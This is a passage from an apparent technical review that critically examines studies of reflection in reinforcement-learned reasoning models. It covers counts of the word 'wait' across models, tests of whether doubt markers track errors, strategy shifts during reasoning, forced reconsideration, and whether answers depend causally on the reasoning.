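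The random-reward control must use the same clipping and the same number of updates per round of sampling as the main run. With only one update per round, clipping never takes effect, so random rewards may change nothing even if clipping caused much of the increase in the main run. Both kinds of run also need several training seeds, because Shao's runs without clipping show how much results can vary by chance alone. Researchers should compare whole training curves, since code reasoning rose at first with both correct and random rewards and diverged only later.

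The clipping explanation applies best to behaviors that a base model already shows often, like reflection in Qwen2.5 models. It does not readily explain the rise of verification in Mistral-Small-24B or of "wait" in R1-Zero, because both started out rare and clipping should hold back rare tokens. Shao's team tracked code but not verification or backtracking, so its results don't show how those behaviors respond to random rewards. Mistral-Small-24B would be a good model to test this on. An increase in verification with random rewards would be hard to attribute to clipping, while no increase would strengthen the case that correct rewards caused the original rise.

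## Where the word "wait" comes from

Clipping does not readily explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to write "wait" so often. Kou and colleagues traced the word through models whose developers published more of the training history than DeepSeek did. Nearly all of these models had learned "wait" from their training text before any reinforcement learning.

### Counting one word in 120 models

Kou and colleagues measured 120 finished models, plus intermediate checkpoints from several training runs. Each model answered problems from MATH-500, and the team counted how often it wrote "wait", in any spelling, per 1,000 generated tokens. Unlike DeepSeek's totals, this rate does not rise just because answers get longer. The team counts the word as absent if a model writes it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Models that use the word typically write it about four times per 1,000 tokens, so the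 exact threshold seldom matters.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

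*From Kou and colleagues. A reasoning trace is a full worked answer, usually one that another reasoning model wrote.*

This evidence about the word's origin is observational. The models in different rows also differ in size, developer and data. The counts can show at which stage of training the word appeared, but not which examples were responsible.

### Zero RL on base models without the word

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 17 of them, "wait" stayed below the threshold. Kou and colleagues report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18 runs, but the accuracies they list give that median only for those 17, and about 41 points for all 18. In their own GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 16.9 to 76.0 percent, and the final model never wrote "wait" in nearly a million tokens.

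The absence of "wait" has been repeated under more varied conditions than most results on reflection. The runs come from several teams and use different algorithms, prompts and training problems. Two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differed only in the training seed, and both ended without a single "wait", at 74.4 and 74.2 percent accuracy. The base models varied less, though. Seventeen of the 18 runs started from a Qwen model and the other from Mistral-Small-24B, and all of these models are far smaller than R1-Zero.

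The team excluded some released models because they scored far below their developers' published accuracy in the team's own tests. It adopted this rule only after seeing the low scores, which could look like cherry-picking, but without the rule the count would be 22 of 23.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the word counts. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8, 35.8 or 50.4 percent before training, depending on the prompt, so part of the median gain probably comes from low starting scores.

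A published transcript can make a rare behavior look typical. The paper on DAPO, another zero-RL model built on Qwen2.5-32B, presents a case in which the model had started to write "wait a moment". Kou and colleagues found fewer than 0.01 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in the released model's output and regard the case as isolated.

#### The exception

The exception is a model from General-Reasoner, a project that applies zero RL to mathematics and other subjects. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a self-correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." When Kou and colleagues sampled the model again with three other seeds, they got rates between 0.14 and 0.18, and a lower temperature gave 0.37. The trained model therefore reliably writes "wait", although the rate varies much more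 than the published interval of 0.24 to 0.34 suggests.

The result did not recur when the base model or the recipe changed. Qwen3-14B-Base trained with General-Reasoner's recipe ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. The team's own GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base started at 0.02, was at 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, and fell to 0.03 by step 400.

Kou and colleagues suspect that "wait" was latent in the 4-billion-parameter base model, because Qwen3's pretraining had a stage with more reasoning and synthetic text. That is plausible, but chance could also have contributed, as it can whenever a behavior is very rare at the start. The team ran each condition only once, so it can't separate the effect of chance from that of the training recipe.

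### Training text that contains the word

It is easiest to trace when "wait" appeared in the OLMo-3 models because the Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from every stage of their training. During pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, which used data that included reasoning traces, and 4.94 in the finished base model. Anyone who looked only at OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning could have attributed the word to that training, even though the base model already used it.

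Before mid-training, the model solved about 0.1 percent of the problems, so it may have written little that resembled a solution and had few occasions to use the word. But greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 models solve many problems without writing "wait". Human annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled uses to be reflective after mid-training, compared with 2 of 27 before. This fell short of the 75 percent bar that Kou and colleagues had set in advance, so they claim only that the word arrived at this stage.

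Other base models fit the pattern. MiMo-7B-Base, from Xiaomi, and SmolLM3-3B-Base both had reasoning data in their pretraining, and they write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. The older OLMo 2 base model writes it 0.16 times, and its later versions, trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, almost never write it. All four Qwen3.5 base models write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times. A team that repeats the R1-Zero experiment on a recent base model may therefore start with a model that already writes "wait" regularly, which Qwen2.5 did not.

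Models also pick up "wait" from fine-tuning on reasoning traces. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with less than 0.01 times for the base model. The one model of 14 that did not pick up the word, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. If a model already uses the word, more traces change little. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that OLMo-3's Think models were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million traces by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The rate of "wait" fell only from 5.1 to 4.8 during that fine-tuning.

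Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared fine-tuning on traces with zero RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the base model on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the wrong answers. The distilled model scored 61.2 percent on AIME 2024. Three released zero-RL models from the same base, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored between 27.3 and 50.6 percent.

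The distilled model often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", as DeepSeek-R1 does. DAPO hardly ever used these words, much like the base model, and the other zero-RL models behaved similarly. Answer length can't explain the difference, because Open-Reasoner-Zero's answers were also long, averaging about 10,200 tokens compared with about 14,000 for the distilled model. Problem difficulty doesn't explain why zero-RL models hardly ever write "wait" on MATH-500, because they hardly ever write it on these much harder problems either.

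### Recipes that multiply or erase the word

Once a model has the word, reinforcement learning can make it more common, leave it about as common, or remove it.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Uses per 1,000 tokens before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | Released RL-Zero recipe | 5.07 | 12.68 | 2.5 |
| MiMo-7B base | Released RL-Zero recipe | 4.95 | 6.62 | 1.3 |
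| OLMo-3 7B base | The team's GRPO without a penalty for drift | about 5 | about 4 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "Wait," | The team's GRPO | 7.52 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a longer token limit (finished answers only) | The team's GRPO | 7.45 | below 0.01 | 0.0003 |

*From Kou and colleagues.*

The two runs from the OLMo-3 base model make the clearest comparison. After 400 steps, the released run had raised the rate to 1.58 times the base model's, while the team's GRPO run had lowered it to 0.81 times. In a third run, with a small penalty for drift (the KL penalty), the ratio was 0.97 for all answers and 1.13 for finished ones. Under the team's preset rule, that result is undetermined. The penalty may not be the difference between the recipes, since Karouzos, Tan and Aletras describe the reinforcement learning behind OLMo-3's Think models as a GRPO variant without one.

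Each of these conditions is a single training run, as is each released checkpoint series in the study. Chance should matter less here than for General-Reasoner, because a word that occurs about five times per 1,000 tokens appears in every batch. Still, only repeating the runs with different seeds could show how much of the difference between 1.58 and 0.81 comes from the recipe.

#### How the rate changes with the test

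Test settings can change how often a model writes "wait" more than training did. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29 percent of its answers hit the length limit. The base model wrote it 5.1 times per 1,000 tokens at the same temperature.

How often the model writes "wait" also varies widely across problems and prompts. OLMo-3's RL-Zero training raised the rate from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the much harder AIME 2024. If the word reflected how much a problem gave the model to doubt, the increase should have been larger on AIME. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the rate rose from 0.03 to 0.22 with a prompt that included worked examples.

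The OLMo-3 model also used "wait" differently after RL-Zero training. Kou and colleagues followed one problem that the model solved before, during and after training. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times in an answer of 2,162 tokens, and the final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764. The base model typically wrote sentences like "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right. Across all answers, the average length of sentences beginning with "wait" fell from 11.8 to 6.1 words.

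#### Seeding the word and losing it

The team also tested directly whether reinforcement learning amplifies a word learned from training text. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,", then applied 400 steps of GRPO. The team had predicted that the word's rate would increase, but it fell from 7.52 to zero in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

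Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward. Training therefore favored short answers, and "wait" could have disappeared because the answers got shorter. To check this, Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at answers that ended normally. "Wait" disappeared almost completely again, so the short limit was not the cause.

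They conclude that their recipe penalizes the word itself, but a second comparison makes this less clear. When the same solutions had "Next," in place of "Wait,", reinforcement learning kept only about 12 percent of those uses. Training therefore removed most uses of a neutral opener too, though it removed a larger share of the uses of "wait". An opener that "Next," can replace probably contributed little to the solution, so the experiment may not tell us much about a "wait" that introduces a useful check. In Gandhi's Countdown experiments, backtracking introduced by fine-tuning became more common during reinforcement learning.

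### Whether "wait" responds to errors

To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues used a planted-error test and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences after the correct or faulty beginning of a solution. The hit rate H is the share of faulty beginnings that drew a marker, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct ones that did. Two standard measures from signal detection theory combine them:

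d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well doubt markers separate faulty beginnings from correct ones, and it is 0 if the markers are equally frequent after both. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model produces doubt markers overall, with lower values meaning more markers.

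| OLMo-3 7B | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Any revision marker: d′ | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Any revision marker: c | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| "Wait" alone: d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| "Wait" alone: c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

*From Kou and colleagues.*

The word "wait" became more closely connected to errors as it became more common, although the team had predicted the reverse. This is the best evidence in the study that reinforcement learning changed more than vocabulary. The trained model also voiced doubt more readily, but the increase came mostly after real errors. For any revision marker, false alarms rose only from 34.7 to 37.8 percent, while the published values imply that hits rose from about 57 to about 78 percent. The criterion falls when either rate rises, so a lower criterion does not necessarily mean many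 more false alarms.

A "wait" in an ordinary answer is still weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in twenty were wrong and the rates from the test applied, about 13 percent of the trained model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 11 percent for the base model. The test also measures only whether the model's output expresses doubt, not whether the model corrects the step.

The change did not recur in the Think models, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. At 7 billion parameters, d′ went from 0.82 to 1.02 and the criterion hardly moved. At 32 billion, d′ went from 0.97 to 0.86 and the criterion rose slightly. Like the finding on the word's frequency, the finding on sensitivity comes from a single RL-Zero run.

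### A judge model that reversed the trend

Kou and colleagues also examined whether the OLMo-3 model revised its work more often after RL-Zero training. Two judge models labeled sentences as revisions or not. To check the judges, ten annotators with PhD-level training, who did not see the judges' labels, agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint.

| Who labeled the sentences | Revisions in the base model | Revisions at a late checkpoint |
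|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became half as common according to the first judge's labels, but much more common according to the human labels. The two sets of labels still agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa is calculated over all the sentences together, but the judge's mistakes were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it labeled revisions that the humans did not. Such errors can reverse a comparison between checkpoints even when overall agreement looks acceptable.

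The audit is small, and its human estimate of 15.9 percent has an interval of 4.4 to 36.0 percent. It also does not show that GPT-4o, the judge Zeng's team used, makes the same mistake. But a judge that overcounts revisions in base models would hide a real increase during training, so the flat curves for the larger Qwen2.5 models need a human check at the start and end of training. The increase on Mistral-Small-24B is less vulnerable to this error because the judge flagged almost no revisions in its base model.

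It is still unclear whether the word "wait" itself prompts a revision, because unreliable labels also spoiled the experiment that tested this. The team inserted "Wait," after correct steps, and a judge found revisions more often than after "Next,". But the judge missed about three quarters of the revisions that humans identified, and an automatic search for changed values did worse.

### Re-checking without the word

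Kou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reflect without writing "wait". Zeng's judge found verification and backtracking in about half of Mistral-Small-24B's answers after zero RL, yet Kou's team found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the released model. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer. If both measurements are right, this model probably checks its work in other words.

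The same distinction largely resolves the conflict with Open-Reasoner-Zero. Hu and colleagues reported more pronounced reflection after about step 680, but the finished 32-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Their curve shows the length of answers rather than how often "wait" appears, and an answer can count as reflective just for containing "however,". The released code is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "Wait," at the start of a sentence.

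Many matches probably come from the word "however." In Kou's GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math, it made up at least 99.6 percent of the revision words that opened sentences. This evidence is indirect, because Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers have not published a count for each pattern, and their code would also miss a capitalized "However."

The developers' impression from reading the outputs could still be correct. Hu, Lu and colleagues print an Open-Reasoner-Zero answer in which the 36th step of a geometry solution begins "Going back to the coordinates and distance", which returns to earlier work without a typical marker. But when they had GPT-4o count changes of approach and signs of self-monitoring, zero-RL models showed no significant increase over their base model.

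Hu, Lu and colleagues also prevented their distilled model from writing "wait", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and similar words. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent. GPT-4o still counted 4.6 signs of self-monitoring per answer, down from 7.6. In one answer the model switched to Chinese for expressions of doubt, including a phrase that means "but wait a moment". A ban on "but" also disrupts ordinary reasoning, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the value of reflection.

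The word can also become common for reasons unrelated to checking. *REA-RL* (2025), a method for shortening answers, penalizes any answer in which "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" are too rare. The added reward is min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1), where D is the share of these words in the answer and D₀.₂ is the 20th percentile of that share in the training data. An answer with half that share loses 0.5, regardless of what follows the words. The penalty is meant to keep the pressure for short answers from removing reflection, but a model could avoid the penalty by writing "wait" and continuing as before.

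Even real reflection may help for reasons other than error correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located where eight reasoning models produced candidate answers. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, mainly because the first candidate was right more often. The models did not get better at correcting a wrong one.

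## A million reasoning traces searched for moments of insight

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested whether answers improve when a model drops one approach partway through and takes up another. They examined just over a million answers, mostly from models they had trained themselves and saved at regular intervals. The study was published in January 2026 and again in July in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They conclude that such shifts are rare, seldom help, and are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". Their data support the claim of rarity reasonably well, at least for the kind of shift they looked for. The data are much weaker evidence on whether shifts help, because a model has most reason to switch approaches when the first one is already failing.

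### A definition in three conditions

The formal definition of an "aha" moment applies to a problem and a checkpoint, so a single answer can't qualify. For a given problem, let Pᵢ(correct) be the probability that the model saved at checkpoint i answers correctly, and let Pᵢ(shift) be the probability that its answer contains a mid-response shift. Checkpoint k is an "aha" moment for that problem if

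1. Pᵢ(correct) < δ₁ for every earlier checkpoint i
2. Pᵢ(shift) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i
3. Pₖ(correct | shift) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃

These conditions mean that the model used to fail on the problem and hardly ever shifted strategy on it, and that its answers with a shift are now right more often than its answers overall. All three thresholds default to 0.125. Because the team estimates each probability from eight answers, the first two conditions at this default require that the model gave no correct answer and made no shift at any earlier checkpoint. A resampling test is meant to exclude gains that could be noise.

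Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem at each of steps 0, 50 and 100, and all of them are wrong and contain no shift. At step 150, four of its eight answers contain a shift and are right, while the other four are wrong. Answers with a shift are right 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent overall, so step 150 qualifies. If two of the wrong answers at step 50 had contained a shift, step 150 would not qualify, because the model would already have been changing strategy on this problem.

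The second case matters because Liu and colleagues found that base models already reflect, often without benefit, and suggested that training makes this reflection effective. Under d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's definition, existing reflection that becomes effective is not an "aha" moment.

The second condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on. If a model shifts in 2 percent of its answers to a problem, independently each time, there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 152 answers from the first 19 checkpoints contains a shift. Few problems could therefore qualify at the twentieth checkpoint, regardless of what the model had learned.

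Even with looser thresholds and any positive gain accepted, qualifying cases were extremely rare. Pooled over all tasks and temperatures, the formal detector flagged 1.79 percent of answers, and that figure is probably too high. Under the third condition, at least one of the eight answers must both contain a shift and be right, so at least 12.5 percent of flagged answers should be right. In the paper's breakdown by temperature, only 0 to 2.5 percent of the smallest model's flagged mathematics answers are right, so the detector behind those figures can't have enforced the third condition.

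Some of the cases that do show a gain may be luck. In each of the five mathematics examples that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro print, only one of the eight answers contained a shift, and it was also the only one marked correct. That would happen by chance one time in eight. The grading is also doubtful in one example, where the printed answer is a fraction although the problem asks for a sum of whole numbers (the correct sum is 27).

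### Three tasks and twenty checkpoints

The team trained instruction-tuned models with GRPO, so this is not zero RL. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in separate runs on mathematics (tested on MATH-500), cryptic crosswords, and Rush Hour. Cryptic crossword clues hide a wordplay instruction behind a misleading surface meaning, and Rush Hour is a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B only on mathematics.

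The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which gave 20 for each run of the smallest model and 10 for each of the larger ones. At each checkpoint, the model wrote eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures (0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7). This produced 1,043,200 answers, but they are far from independent. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so its eight answers should be nearly identical.

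A passage counted as a shift only if it contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait", "hold on" or "this fails because", and a material revision, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier result. A keyword search found the candidates and GPT-4o judged them, with "no shift" as the default in doubtful cases. A check that only confirmed a result did not count, so the low rates are compatible with the frequent verification that Zeng's judge found in Mistral-Small-24B.

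GPT-4o agreed well with the human majority (kappa of 0.79), but on only 20 examples. Pairs of human labelers agreed much less with each other (average kappa of 0.42), so people found it hard to decide what counts as a change of strategy.

### Accuracy with and without a shift

| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
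| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| All | 6.31% | 29.0% | 6.6% |

*From d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, over all checkpoints and temperatures.*

The paper's most striking contrast, which involves the smallest model, comes mostly from pooling the three tasks. Across all three, that model's answers were right 2.57 percent of the time with a shift and 16.44 percent without one. About 83 percent of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. If shifts had made no difference within any task, answers with a shift would still have been right only about 5.2 percent of the time, so the mix of tasks accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points.

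The mathematics rows are better evidence because they compare answers on one task, and the gap is large for all three models. By contrast, shifted answers did better than the rest on crosswords. Their advantage was largest at temperature 0, where 36.6 percent were right compared with about 8 percent of the rest, but it reversed at 0.7.

One possible reason is that the prompt leaks a test answer. The crossword instructions include a worked example for "Shoe liner at home on fish", which is also one of the test clues. The example tries a hidden word, rejects it, and then arrives at INSOLE. In an answer that the paper presents as an "aha" moment, the model repeats this re-evaluation almost word for word. Copying the example gives the model both a shift and a correct answer. The paper doesn't list results by clue, so the size of this effect is unknown.

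### What problem fixed effects remove

Shifts may cluster on hard problems, and that alone can make them look harmful. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to an easy problem and gets 90 right, then writes 100 answers to a hard problem and gets 10 right. It shifts in 10 of the easy answers and 30 of the hard ones, and shifting has no effect on accuracy for either problem. Overall, 12 of the 40 answers with a shift are right (30 percent), compared with 88 of the 160 without one (55 percent).

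d'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore also fitted regressions with problem fixed effects, which give each problem its own baseline accuracy. The estimate then comes from comparing answers to the same problem, and a problem that the model always or never solves contributes nothing. In the example above, the estimated effect would be zero. In the real data, the mathematics gap became much smaller but did not disappear.

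| Mathematics, all temperatures | Raw gap (points) | Gap with problem fixed effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −17.6 | −5.3 |

On crosswords, the 10.5-point advantage fell to 3.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Differences between problems thus explain more than half of the raw gap in every row and on crosswords.

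The remaining gap still doesn't show that shifts do harm, because fixed effects don't remove differences between answers to the same problem. Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times. Fifty answers start well and end right. The other 50 start badly and would all end wrong, but the model changes strategy in ten of them and gets three of those right. Answers with a shift are then right 30 percent of the time and the other 90 are right 56 percent of the time, even though no shift did harm and the shifts raised the number of right answers from 50 to 53. Liu's comparison of R1-Zero's answers with and without reflection has the same weakness.

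To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to stop the model just before it changes course, then sample many continuations with and without the change. The observational data show only that a shift is not usually a sign of a correct answer when these models do mathematics.

Some shifted answers may also have been wrong only because the model ran out of tokens. The instructions limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, and a model that abandons one attempt for another needs more tokens than one that finishes its first.

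### Whether shifts improve with training

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to correct itself, shifts should become more useful during training. At a temperature of 0.7, the smallest model's shifts were associated with lower accuracy on mathematics (by 6.2 points with problem fixed effects) and crosswords (by 3.1 points), and with almost no difference on Rush Hour. In the plotted curves, the raw accuracy gap between traces with and without shifts stays near or below zero throughout training.

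Only the curves support this conclusion. The regression controls for training step, but it estimates one average effect of shifting for the whole run, so it would not detect an effect that changed from negative to positive during training. Detecting such a change would require an interaction term between shifting and training step.

The models also improved little during training, which left little for the shifts to contribute to. Over 950 steps, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 31 to 35 percent on MATH-500 and from 7.7 to 10 percent on crosswords, which is three more of the 130 clues. Its accuracy on Rush Hour stayed at practically zero. Over 500 steps, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 61.6 to 66.4 percent on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B from 40.2 to 48.4. In Shao's experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added 29 points on the same test. Five runs with small gains are weak evidence about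 shifts in a run like R1-Zero's, where accuracy rose far more. The limit of 750 tokens also prevented the growth in response length that accompanied R1-Zero's reflection.

Some of the shifts also followed instructions in the prompts, so they weren't spontaneous. The mathematics prompt told the model to repeat its steps "as many times as necessary" if it found an error. The crossword prompt gave the exact words to use after a failed check: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." These instructions make the rarity of the shifts more striking, but they also prevent the experiment from measuring how often the models would reconsider unprompted.

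#### Training seeds

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro released five trained models, one for each combination of model and task, and they describe no repeated run with another training seed. ACL has its contributors fill in a form that asks, among other things, whether results come from a single run. In reply, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, list variation across prompts, agreement between labels and bootstrap intervals, but no variation across training runs. Their million answers therefore show how five particular models behave when sampled again and again. Shift rates on mathematics ranged from 1.5 to 5 percent across the three models, and with one run each, nobody can tell how much of that range is due to the base model and how much to chance in training.

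### Conflicting shift rates

To see whether the results carry over to better-known models, the team also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The April 2026 version of the paper gives two shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, 0 to 0.25 percent in the text and 4.96 percent in the main table. The counts in the appendix confirm the table's figure. They show 188, 207, 204 and 194 shifts at the four temperatures of the main experiment, with 4,000 answers at each, for a total of 793 in 16,000, or 4.96 percent. The range in the text matches none of the tables.

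An earlier set of results in the paper had only one answer per problem. It included three shifts in 500 answers at temperature 0 and two in 500 at temperature 0.05. At the rate in the later results, each set of 500 would have contained about 25 shifts. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain the difference, so something in the prompting, the answers or the labeling must have changed.

The rates for the team's own models conflict as well. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7, the main analysis reports shifts in 2.2 percent of mathematics answers and 11.4 percent of Rush Hour answers. An appendix comparison of three detectors lists about 0.3 percent for both tasks, with the same model, temperature and judge. Shifts are a minority in all of these figures, so the claim that they are rare still holds, but the exact rates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

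A bigger problem is that DeepSeek-R1's answers without a shift were right only 53 to 56 percent of the time on MATH-500, far below R1-Zero's 95.9 percent. A short token limit or strict answer matching could have caused this. The judge also received only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 writes so much that it may shift later than that. The test therefore shows little about how often DeepSeek-R1 shifts under normal conditions, or how well its shifts work.

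### Forcing the model to reconsider

In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had the models answer each problem, then queried them again with the "Wait, we need to reconsider" sentence added. They added it to every problem, whether or not the first answer was wrong, which avoids the selection that distorts the comparison of spontaneous shifts.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 8.4 points across 320,000 pairs of answers. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Adding one sentence raised accuracy about twice as much as 950 steps of training had. The gain was 0.45 points on crosswords and negligible on Rush Hour.

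The effect of forced reconsideration depends on the model. On smaller samples of mathematics answers, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.2. The abstract's statement that it "reliably improves accuracy" is therefore true of the two Qwen models but not of Llama.

It is also unclear whether reconsidering caused the gain. A second attempt gives the model another chance to finish within the token limit and to format its answer properly. The team tried three other wordings, but all told the model that its reasoning might be wrong or needed checking. A neutral sentence, like the "Next," that Kou's team used as a control for "Wait,", would have shown how much a second attempt helps by itself.

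The team also argues that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain. It measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is close to zero when one token is nearly certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. In the 20% of mathematics answers with the highest average entropy, forced reconsideration added 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 points in the rest.

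Part of that difference would arise without any reconsideration. High-entropy answers tend to be ones that went unusually badly, and a fresh attempt at the same problem would usually be closer to the model's normal level. When the team controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, the link almost disappeared. Over 464,000 pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. A much smaller test, with 500 pairs for each of the three wordings, gave factors of 2.2 to 2.5. The larger sample is more convincing, so entropy is a doubtful guide to when a model should reconsider.

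### Checks that only confirm

A model can also reach an answer, re-examine it and keep it, which is called confirmatory reflection. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's detector does not count such passages, but *First Try Matters* was designed to find them. It found that what a model wrote after its first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer, so the first try largely determined the result.

The eight models in that study reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, but the study counted reflection only after the first candidate answer. On MATH-500 that answer appeared early and several more followed, whereas on AIME it appeared late and fewer followed. The count leaves out any reconsidering a model does before it reaches an answer, such as dropping two approaches, and hard problems probably involve more of this. The result therefore may not mean that the models reconsidered too little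 on hard problems, where errors are likely.

Together, the two studies suggest that many re-checks in transcripts confirm earlier work and that real changes of strategy are much less common. Confirmation can still be worthwhile, because passing a check that would have caught an error makes the answer more trustworthy, even though accuracy stays the same.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

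A re-check can't improve the answer if the model settled on it before writing any reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning off early. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

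CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the eventual answer or some other answer. If the model is already 90 percent sure of its answer before it starts and stays there, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10 percent for the first half of the reasoning and 90 percent for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 when measured in bits.

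Yu and colleagues' second measure is sufficiency of reasoning. They delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

The team trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and problems. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the model's answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well.

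The starting model mattered here too. Tasks with high CIR before training tended to have high CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). Countdown was among the tasks where CIR rose, which fits the earlier evidence that trying and checking combinations helps there. On matrix manipulation, by contrast, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

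CIR applies to the reasoning as a whole, so a high value doesn't show that the re-checks contributed. Re-checks can even lower it. If the model in the example with a CIR of 0.27 added a confirmation as long as the original reasoning, and the probability of the answer stayed at 90 percent throughout, CIR would fall by half, although the original reasoning mattered as much as before. This effect probably doesn't explain the declines that Yu and colleagues observed, since CIR tended to rise on tasks where the reasoning became longer.

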